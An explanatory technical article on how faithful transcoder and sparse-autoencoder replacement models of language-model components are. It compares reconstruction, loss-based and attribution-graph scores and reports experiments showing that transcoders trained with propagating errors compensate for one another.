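# Testing the faithfulness of transcoder and sparse-autoencoder replacement models

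## Replacement models and what it means for one to be faithful

A replacement model is a copy of a neural network in which researchers have swapped some components for approximations that are easier to understand. Researchers use them in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. They mostly study language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The components of these models are hard to understand directly, so researchers train a sparse network, in which only a few units are active at any moment, to imitate a component. They put it in the component's place and explain how the resulting copy works. They then use that explanation for the original network, which is justified only if the copy is faithful.

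### The parts of a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long vector. Every layer adds something to that vector and passes it on, and the running total is the residual stream. A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads move information between positions in the text, each head weighting the tokens it draws on by a set of numbers, its attention pattern. Its MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position on its own. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and $m^{\ell}$ is the stream after attention has added to it, then

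$$m^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \text{Attn}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad x^{\ell+1} = m^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(m^{\ell}).$$

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. These equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each component uses it.

Most of the replacement happens at the MLP, which multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix: $\text{MLP}(m) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 m + b_1) + b_2$. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the activations of the layer's neurons. A list of neurons would be a fair description of the layer if each neuron were active for one recognisable thing, such as the colour blue, but many are polysemantic, meaning they are strongly active on several concepts that look unrelated. The usual explanation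 is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) class superposition as a hypothesis, not an established fact about large models, and note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

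If concepts lie along directions rather than on single neurons, researchers can look for a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are needed to describe the activations at any one token. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature.

There is now some evidence against this premise. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the directions of every feature in 13 publicly available transcoders (sparse stand-ins for an MLP layer, defined below) with those of individual neurons. Many features matched a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. In late layers, these "neuron features" accounted for around half of all feature activity or more. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker activations were harder to interpret. Features were better at picking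 out narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the selected feature contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. It is therefore less clear than before how much features add over neurons, at least in the later half of a network.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

One formula covers all the sparse networks in use. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on a software library for this kind of analysis, write it as

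$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $h$ is an activation from one place in the model, and $\hat{h}'$ is an estimate of the activation at a target place. Each row of the first matrix, the encoder, is a direction, and its product with $h$ measures how far $h$ points along that direction. The function $f$ then sets most of these products to zero. ReLU zeroes negative values, JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold, and Top-k zeroes all but the $k$ largest. The result, $z$, is the list of feature activations. Each column of the second matrix, the decoder, is the direction that one feature adds to the output, and the output is the sum of these columns, each scaled by its feature's activation. The list $z$ is often 32 or more times as long as $h$, but the average number of features active per token, called the L0,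 is small. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is most active.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same vector as input and target. It rebuilds $h$ from a few features, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$, is the sparsity penalty. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) can't use it. With the sum, the SAE could lower the penalty without losing accuracy by making every activation tiny and every decoder column huge. People training SAEs usually prevent this by holding the columns at length one.

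A transcoder has the MLP's input as its input and the MLP's output as its target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained one at a time for single layers, a design now known as a per-layer transcoder (PLT). The loss changes in one place only:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLT}} = \|\text{MLP}(m) - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,m + b_{\text{enc}}), \quad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

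A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers the whole depth of the model at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features at layer $\ell$ and the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output $y^{\ell}$ are

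$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,m^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

so that features from every earlier layer contribute to the estimate. Training minimises the error at all $L$ layers together, plus a penalty on every feature $i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

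In the penalty, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all of a feature's decoder vectors, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off for large values, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. This brings the penalty closer to a count of active features.

CLTs take a lot of compute and memory because the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the depth. A 40-layer model needs 820 of them, while per-layer transcoders need 40. Public releases reflect this difference. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists CLTs only for the two smallest models (270 million and 1 billion).

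### Describing a vector and describing a computation

Dunefsky and colleagues turned to transcoders because SAEs make it hard to trace a computation through an MLP. An SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To learn how a feature before the MLP affects a feature after it, a researcher has to test the connection on particular inputs, and the answer holds only for those inputs. For example, a feature for Polish surnames might activate a later feature on one sentence but have no effect on it in another, and a feature for English surnames might activate the same later feature on a third. With transcoders, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input, multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. This dot product is fixed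 once training ends, so a researcher can calculate it from the weights alone, and it describes the connection in the replacement model for every input.

That convenience came with a risk that the field underrated at the time, as Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. An SAE models what activations contain, while a transcoder models how a layer computes. In Olah's view, an SAE's features are a valid description of the activations if they are understandable and add up to them. But a transcoder can have understandable features and low error on its training text and still compute the right vectors in a different way from the layer it models.

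A transcoder can have zero error on its training text and still describe the layer incorrectly. Suppose an MLP writes a vector $v$ whenever a direction for "France" is active in the residual stream, and a direction for "Paris" is active in exactly the same places in the training text. A transcoder feature that reads "Paris" and writes $v$ has zero error on that text. But if we remove "France" from the stream and leave "Paris" in, the MLP stops writing $v$ while the transcoder continues to write it. An SAE trained on the MLP's output cannot fail in this way because its input is that output, so its feature for $v$ switches off when $v$ is no longer present. However, the SAE feature doesn't show what caused the MLP to write $v$.

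Even so, SAE features may not be the ones the model itself uses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an experiment on a controlled testbed where the true features are known. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.465 for the SAE's decoder. The paper's explanation is that an SAE can reach low error with features that are geometrically convenient but play no part in the mechanism, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour. This evidence suggests that the transcoder's harder task leads it to the right features more often than the SAE's task does, though with an average similarity of 0.709, many of its features could still be wrong.

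### Running the copy

To run a full replacement model built from a CLT, the researcher feeds in a prompt and lets attention run as usual. At each layer, the CLT's encoder computes that layer's features from the residual stream, and the researcher replaces the MLP's output with the sum of what features at this and earlier layers write to that layer. PLTs work the same way, except that each layer's reconstruction uses only that layer's features. With an SAE, the researcher replaces the activation vector at the chosen place with the SAE's reconstruction of it. Some versions now replace attention as well. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes "Complete Replacement Models" from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which combine transcoders with a sparse form of attention.

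The transcoder was trained on residual streams from the original model, but in a full replacement model, its inputs from the second replaced layer onward already contain its own errors. These errors can compound with depth, and Ameisen and colleagues report a significant gap between the outputs of their full replacement model and those of the original.

They therefore do most of their analysis on a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalisation factors, and, for each layer and token position, the error $e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. They then hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values and add each error back as a constant. Every activation and logit then equals the original's exactly.

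That equality holds by construction. Even a transcoder with random weights would satisfy it, because the constant error terms supply whatever the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. If someone changes an activation, the original model recomputes its attention and MLP outputs, while the local replacement model keeps its attention patterns and error terms fixed.

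Fixing those quantities makes the input to each feature a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, the token embeddings and the error terms. An attribution graph shows these sums for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens, the errors and the candidate outputs, and each arrow gives the size of one node's direct effect on another. Researchers prune the graph to its most influential part and treat what remains as a hypothesis about how the original model produced its output.

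### Same output, different steps

Two sorting algorithms can return the same list by very different steps. Selection sort swaps the smallest number into first place on its first pass, then fills each later place in the same way without changing the earlier places. Bubble sort goes along the list swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass makes no swaps. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, both return 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list of numbers. But if we overwrite the last entry with 0 after each algorithm's first pass and let it continue, bubble sort returns 0, 1, 2, 3, while selection sort returns 1, 0, 3, 4 because it has already filled first place.

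Comparing the returned lists measures output agreement, which for a replacement model is how closely its next-token predictions match the original's on the same text. Overwriting the last entry was one test of mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the copy produces its outputs by the same steps as the original. *Circuit Tracing* uses the term both for having learned the same mechanisms and for a measurement of how similarly the two models respond to perturbations (deliberate changes to an activation during a run). A copy could do well on this measurement without having learned the same mechanisms, since it might respond correctly to every perturbation anyone has tried and wrongly to the next.

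The sorting example also shows why the problem may not be as bad as it sounds. After one pass, selection sort holds 1, 3, 4, 2 and bubble sort holds 1, 3, 2, 4, so we could have told them apart by comparing the lists in memory, without tampering with either. Olah makes this point in defence of transcoders. Training forces them to match the original layer by layer, with a single nonlinear step each time, which limits how far their mechanism can diverge. The mechanism can still differ within a single step, as it does in the France and Paris case. Ameisen and colleagues concede that, in their own method, even a CLT with zero error on its training distribution might have learned a fundamentally different function from the original's and go badly wrong on other inputs.

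Papers use the word "faithful" in different ways. Dunefsky and colleagues apply it to the reconstruction term of the loss, and also to how little a model's prediction loss rises when a transcoder replaces an MLP. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) separates "output faithfulness", which concerns next-token predictions, from "internal faithfulness", which concerns both how closely hidden states match and what happens when only some layers are replaced. All of these are clean-data evaluations, which score the replacement model on unaltered inputs from roughly its training distribution. They don't always give consistent results. In the *Transcoder Adapters* experiments, dropping one term from the training loss left the hidden-state error low but made predictions substantially worse when the researchers replaced only part of the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that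 a small set of the original neurons, with a trained linear correction, could preserve the model's predictions better than transcoders while reconstructing the MLP's output less accurately.

An attribution graph contains claims of the form "this feature activates that one, which makes this token more likely". Each claim implies something about what the original model would have done without the first feature. Removing that feature would put the network in a state that the text never produced, but clean-data evaluation compares the original and replacement models only in states that text does produce. Agreement in those states may still be informative about the others, because a replacement model that matches the original at every layer on a lot of varied text has fewer ways to be wrong than one that matches only its final answers. The question is therefore how strongly a good score on clean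 text supports claims about the steps inside the original model.

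## The usual scores on clean text

On clean text, researchers can compare the original and replacement models' internal vectors or output predictions, or measure how much of an attribution graph runs through features instead of error terms. The same replacement model can score very well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

### Comparing the vectors

For an MLP layer with output $y$ and reconstruction $\hat{y}$, the normalised mean squared error (NMSE) is

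$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_i \|y_i - \hat{y}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|y_i\|^2},$$

where the sums run over the tokens of the test text. A perfect reconstruction has an NMSE of 0, and one that always outputs zeros has an NMSE of 1. Explained variance compares the same error with how much the output varies around its mean $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|y_i - \hat{y}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|y_i - \bar{y}\|^2}.$$

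A reconstruction that outputs the mean every time explains none of the variance.

NMSE and the fraction of variance explained can give different impressions when a layer's outputs have a large mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the squared length of $y$ averages 100 and that the mean accounts for 80 of this, leaving a variance of 20. A replacement with an average squared error of 10 has an NMSE of 10%, but it explains only half the variance.

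Reconstruction error also means little without the L0, since a transcoder can usually lower its error by activating more features. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for their 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with a normalised error of about 11.5%, averaged across layers, and an L0 of 88. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and did worse on both measures, with an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235.

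Some transcoders are much less sparse than this. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, trained one transcoder per layer on CLIP and DINOv2, two networks that turn images into vectors. Each transcoder keeps 1,024 of its 49,152 features active, although the vectors it reconstructs have only 768 dimensions. A transcoder with more active features than dimensions has so much freedom to match its target that a low error would be weak evidence that it had found the right features. Ding and colleagues also trained the transcoders on photographs but traced circuits on simple icons, so an error measured on the photographs wouldn't measure how well the transcoders work on the icons.

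NMSE and explained variance also treat errors in every direction alike, but a small error in a direction that later layers use can change the prediction more than a large error in a direction they don't use. This is a reason to check the predictions as well.

### Comparing the predictions

A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative log probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

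$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

The simplest score for a replacement is the rise in cross-entropy loss, $\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{repl}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}$, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. A rise of 0.2 nats means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability fell by about 18%.

To judge whether a given rise is large, researchers often compare it with the damage from an ablation, which here means overwriting the activation with something uninformative. The fraction of loss recovered is

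$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \text{CE}_{\text{repl}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \text{CE}_{\text{orig}}}.$$

A replacement scores 100% if its loss equals the original's and 0% if it is no better than the ablation. Zero ablation overwrites the activation with zeros, while mean ablation overwrites it with its average over a dataset. Mean ablation usually does less damage, so it gives a stricter score.

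The rise in loss has a blind spot, because it depends only on the tokens that came next. A replacement could give some of those tokens more probability than the original did and others less, and end up with the same loss while making different predictions throughout. KL divergence compares the full distributions instead. If the original gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the replacement gives it $q(v)$, then

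$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

This is never negative, so differences at one position can't cancel differences at another.

Top-1 agreement is the fraction of positions at which both models have the same most likely token. It is easy to understand but ignores nearly everything else about the two distributions. In another invented example, the original gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and the replacement gives them 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. The top tokens differ, but the KL divergence is only 0.006. At another position, the original gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the replacement gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The top tokens agree, but the KL divergence is 0.226, almost 40 times as large. Top-1 agreement is therefore sensitive to tiny errors when the original's top tokens are nearly tied, but can miss large errors when one token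 is far more likely than the rest.

The last of these scores converts the rise in loss into training compute. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI. The loss of a language model falls in a predictable way as developers spend more compute on training it, so we can ask how much compute would have produced a model with the replacement's loss. If loss follows the power law $\text{CE} = aC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the training compute and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants, then the fraction of pretraining compute recovered is

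$$\frac{C_{\text{repl}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} = \left(\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{orig}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{repl}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

### One replacement, several verdicts

An invented example shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 nats. Replacing the residual stream at one middle layer with an SAE's reconstruction raises the loss to 2.20. Replacing it with zeros raises the loss to 12.00, and replacing it with its mean raises the loss to 7.00. Let $\alpha$ be 0.05.

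| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss | 2.20 − 2.00 | 0.20 nats (10%) |
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | (12.00 − 2.20) / (12.00 − 2.00) | 98% |
| Loss recovered, mean ablation | (7.00 − 2.20) / (7.00 − 2.00) | 96% |
| Pretraining compute recovered | (2.00 / 2.20)²⁰ | 15% |

The 98% is so high because zero ablation is a very weak baseline. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats, and this model does worse than that with its residual stream zeroed. Any replacement that preserves the basic content of the text will recover nearly all of the difference in loss. But language models learn the basics early in training, and developers spend most of the compute on the last few tenths of a nat. If the SAE increased the loss by twice as much, to 2.40, loss recovered would fall only to 96%, while compute recovered would fall to under 3%.

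Zero ablation can also be a demanding baseline in some places. Zeroing a single MLP in a deep model may do little damage, because the residual stream carries most of the information past it. If zeroing the MLP raised the loss by 0.25 nats, a transcoder that raised it by 0.20 would have recovered only 20%.

Gao and colleagues found such a gap in GPT-4. They trained an SAE with 16 million features, and when they put its reconstructions into the model, the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. This result comes from one SAE in 2024, so it isn't an estimate of what current methods lose. But it shows that a replacement can discard a lot of what a model has learned and still produce fluent predictions.

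I would hesitate to treat compute recovered as the true score, though. It depends heavily on the fitted curve. With an $\alpha$ of 0.10, the SAE in the table would recover 39% of compute instead of 15%. Calculating it also requires the losses of a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, and outside researchers often don't have those losses. Finally, a replacement model with the same loss as a smaller model may not make the same mistakes.

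### Why published figures can't be compared

Published scores differ in how many components the researchers swapped, which tokens they scored and what baseline they used.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders by swapping out one MLP at a time in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, using 3.2 million tokens of web text. They plotted the loss against L0, with the unmodified model as the best case and mean ablation as the worst. In all three models, transcoders did as well as or better than SAEs trained on the MLP's output. But they tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well as the transcoders.

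*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) later reported a different result. It gave the rise in loss as a percentage of the original loss, over 500,000 tokens of web text. On the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with 32 active features, a plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.23% and an SAE by 1.10%. With 64 active features, the figures were 1.46% and 0.79%. The transcoder's features were, however, more interpretable than the SAE's.

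Paulo and colleagues also tested a "skip transcoder", which adds a linear function of the input to the transcoder's output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

The skip transcoder raised the loss by less than the SAE did in all five comparisons, by between 0.43% and 1.00%. But part of this improvement comes from $W_{\text{skip}}$, a dense matrix whose interpretation was left to future work. Components that nobody has explained still count fully toward a score on clean text. For example, a replacement that contained the whole original MLP would score perfectly without explaining anything.

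These percentages are far smaller than the 10% rise in the invented example. With the same $\alpha$ of 0.05, a 1% rise would correspond to recovering about 82% of the compute. The percentages also look much better than the result for the 18-layer CLT of Ameisen and colleagues, whose replacement model matched the original's top token on only about 50% of prompts, but that test was harder in two ways.

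One is that they replaced all 17 of the model's MLPs (the first layer has none). If each replacement alone preserved the top token 96% of the time, and failures were independent, all 17 together would preserve it 50% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and tests that replace several layers follow different protocols, but the calculation shows that transcoders of the same quality could score 96% when one layer is replaced and 50% when all are.

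The other is the choice of tokens. The prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text, with books left out. The researchers kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%, to exclude "boring" ones. Since the original was right on all of these tokens, the replacement was wrong wherever it disagreed, which was on about half of them. Agreement across all tokens would probably have been higher, since confident predictions are harder to overturn. For example, if the original predicted half of all tokens confidently, and a replacement agreed with it on 95% of those and 50% of the rest, their overall agreement would be 72.5%.

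*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores at the other end of the range. The paper studies agent memory, the software that lets a language model store facts from one conversation and use them in a later one. It traces circuits in four of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models using per-layer transcoders. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, it reports 98.7% top-1 agreement and an average KL divergence of 0.0004.

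They used 50 prompts for each of three operations: extracting a fact, deciding what to do with it, and answering from memory. An agreement of 98.7% corresponds to two mismatches in 150 prompts. They scored only one token per prompt, the one right after the fixed opening of a structured answer. When the model was deciding what to do with a fact, for instance, it had to choose among four words. They calculated the KL divergence over only the 100 highest logits.

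Mao and colleagues built their circuits from local replacement models, but they also don't say whether they removed the error terms before measuring this agreement score. If they kept the terms, agreement was automatic and the score is almost no evidence about the transcoders.

They use the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no circuit for extracting facts in the smallest model. That conclusion is too strong even if they did remove the error terms, because a transcoder could preserve the next token while dividing the layer's work among its features in a way that hides the circuit. The difference between 98.7% and 50% also doesn't show that these transcoders are better than Anthropic's CLT, because the two tests were so different.

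### Scores for attribution graphs

The scores described so far apply to a replacement model running on a body of text. They aren't useful for an attribution graph, because its local replacement model always matches the original model's outputs. Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes, using a completeness score and a replacement score.

To calculate both, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, where $A_{t,s}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's strength, and adding up all paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

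$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so every path traced back from the output ends at one or the other. The replacement score is the share that ends at tokens:

$$R = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{\text{out},\,s} .$$

The completeness score asks instead how much of each node's direct input comes from something other than an error node. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from errors, and $w_t$ is the node's influence on the output (counting the output itself as 1), then

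$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t w_t} .$$

Completeness gives partial credit, while the replacement score counts a path only if it runs all the way from the tokens to the output through features. If the output and each feature in a chain get 80% of their input from the previous node and 20% from errors, completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.64 with two steps from token to output, 0.51 with three and 0.41 with four.

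This helps explain the scores for a real prompt, a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone". The CLT graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. For a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give average path lengths of 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. The calculation is rough because the path lengths come from another prompt. Still, it suggests that the CLT scored higher mainly because its paths were shorter, which is an advantage only if the original model also takes fewer steps.

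Researchers read a pruned graph, which is less complete than the full graph because the removed nodes count as errors in the scores. On another prompt, a lightly pruned graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. Completeness fell to 0.70 at the default setting, which left 55 nodes, and to 0.58 at a stricter setting, which left 27.

Low scores are a useful warning. Hanna and colleagues note that when much of the influence in a graph comes from error nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms. High scores are harder to interpret, because both measures use only the local replacement model. A graph built from transcoders like the one that reads "Paris" instead of "France" would have no error nodes on ordinary text, so it would score 1.0 on both measures even though it showed the wrong cause. The scores also leave out how the model chose its attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues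 check the arrows against the original model in separate perturbation tests.

### What clean scores are good for

Clean scores take little compute, because most of them need only a run of each model on the same text. Researchers can so calculate them over millions of tokens, whereas Ameisen and colleagues limited their graph evaluations to 260 prompts because generating graphs takes a lot of compute.

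These scores can also be compared within a study, as long as the researchers keep the model, text, swapped components and baseline the same. Ameisen and colleagues used them to compare CLTs, PLTs and a baseline that kept only the more active neurons. Top-1 agreement improved as the dictionaries grew, and CLTs did better than PLTs with the same total number of features. These comparisons are informative, even though comparing the 50% figure with another paper's 98.7% shows little.

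The strongest argument for clean scores is that a failure shows the replacement's explanation is incomplete. If the replacement predicts the wrong token where the original model predicts the right one, it has missed something the original does, and passing later tests can't change that. The cause could be a missing mechanism or many small inaccuracies that add up, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

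A replacement model can have a good average score and still lack a mechanism that the original uses. Suppose the original uses a mechanism on one token in 10,000, and the replacement's loss is 5 nats higher on those tokens because it lacks the mechanism. Its average loss would rise by only 0.0005 nats, too little to notice. Researchers studying a rare behaviour can reduce this problem by testing on text where the behaviour occurs. Dunefsky and colleagues did so with 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where the second year should be later than the first. When they replaced one MLP in GPT-2 small with a transcoder, the model became worse at this task. They traced part of the decline to a single feature that raised the scores of all years about equally, including earlier ones. An average over millions of tokens of web text would probably not have revealed this decline.

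## Feeding the replacement its own errors

Most transcoders, including those in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release for Google's Gemma 2 models, are trained on activations recorded from the original model. In a full replacement model, though, every transcoder after the first receives inputs that already contain errors from earlier transcoders, so a transcoder's low training error may not predict how well it works there.

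Let $m$ be the input that a layer receives in the original model, $\hat{m}$ the altered input it receives in the replacement, and $T$ the transcoder. The difference between the transcoder's output and the original's has two parts:

$$T(\hat{m}) - \text{MLP}(m) = \big[T(\hat{m}) - \text{MLP}(\hat{m})\big] + \big[\text{MLP}(\hat{m}) - \text{MLP}(m)\big].$$

The first bracket is the transcoder's own error on the altered input. The second is how much the altered input would change the original MLP's output. Training on recorded activations reduces $T(m) - \text{MLP}(m)$, which is in neither bracket. If the transcoder has learned how the layer computes, the first bracket should still be small. Researchers can test this on ordinary text without designing perturbations, because the replacement's own errors alter the inputs.

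### Three ways to run one replacement

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ran such a test at the interpretability company Goodfire. They trained a four-layer transformer on part of the Pile. It has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings, with a 768-dimensional residual stream and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Its loss on held-out text is 2.71 nats. They then trained transcoders for its MLPs and ran them under three protocols.

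The clean-input and error-propagating protocols both replace all four MLPs and add the reconstructions to the residual stream that produces the prediction. In the clean-input protocol, each encoder reads the residual stream as the original model computed it. In the error-propagating protocol, each encoder reads the altered stream, as it would in a normal run of a full replacement model. The single-layer protocol replaces one MLP at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and averages the results over the layers.

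If every transcoder reproduced its MLP exactly, the replacement model would have the original's loss under all three protocols. Because real transcoders make errors, replacing four layers should usually increase the loss more than replacing one, and letting errors propagate may increase it more than giving every encoder a clean input. But if each transcoder is a close approximation, the altered stream is nearly the same as the clean one, so the loss shouldn't depend much on which one the encoders receive.

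### Good scores under one protocol only

Bushnaq and colleagues trained PLTs and CLTs using BatchTopK, a variant of Top-k that fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number at each token. The average was 8, 16 or 32 per layer. They trained the transcoders "end to end", to minimise the KL divergence between the replacement's final predictions and the original's, instead of using the usual loss, which matches each MLP's output. They trained one set of PLTs and CLTs with clean inputs, another with propagating errors, and a third, of PLTs only, one layer at a time.

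The table shows the rise in cross-entropy loss for the PLTs and for VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues propose as an alternative to transcoders.

| Replacement | Rise under its training protocol | Rise under another protocol |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with propagating errors |
| PLTs trained with propagating errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
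| PLTs trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | does not apply | 0.32–0.42 under all three |

A loss increase of 0.18 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 16%, and an increase of 2.9 nats lowers it by about 94%. The same transcoders on the same kind of text could therefore look like a good replacement or a useless one, depending only on which stream their encoders read. CLTs showed the same pattern. Across the experiment, the loss rose 3 to 20 times as much under a mismatched protocol as under the matching one.

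Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that PLTs trained with propagating errors learn to compensate for one another, so that each accounts for both its MLP's computation and the systematic errors of the transcoders before it. End-to-end training permits this because its loss depends only on the final prediction. Suppose the first MLP writes 10 units along some direction and its transcoder writes only 8. A later transcoder can write 2 units more than its own MLP would, and the prediction will be correct. An attribution graph would then show the later layer making a contribution that it never makes in the original model.

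The two kinds of mismatch aren't equally strong evidence. The transcoders trained with clean inputs had never seen altered ones. Their failure on altered inputs shows that they hadn't learned how the MLPs respond outside the training distribution, but it needn't involve any compensation. The failure of the transcoders trained with propagating errors is more serious, because they failed on clean inputs, which are the ones the original's MLPs read. If each transcoder had matched its MLP on those inputs, the loss couldn't have risen by 1.6 nats or more. A researcher who ran the replacement only in the normal way would have measured a rise as low as 0.32 nats and seen no sign of the problem.

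Training on clean inputs doesn't rule out compensation either. The clean stream doesn't contain the errors of earlier transcoders, but an encoder that reads it can still learn to predict them, because the same text determines both the stream and the errors.

PLTs trained one layer at a time have no other transcoders to compensate for, and they behaved much more like independent approximations. If replacing one layer degrades the model's predictions by 0.13 to 0.19 nats and these effects simply add, replacing four should degrade them by 0.52 to 0.76. The measured degradation was 0.56 to 0.99, a little more than the sum. We would expect this if each transcoder makes its own errors and is also somewhat less accurate when its input contains errors from the others.

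These single-layer PLTs are also the closest of the three sets to the transcoders in most circuit-tracing research, which are trained to match recorded MLP outputs. The protocol experiment didn't include transcoders trained that way, so it doesn't show that the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues compensate for one another. Their training loss penalises any departure from each MLP's true output. Errors still build up in their full replacement model, but training didn't reward the later layers for correcting them.

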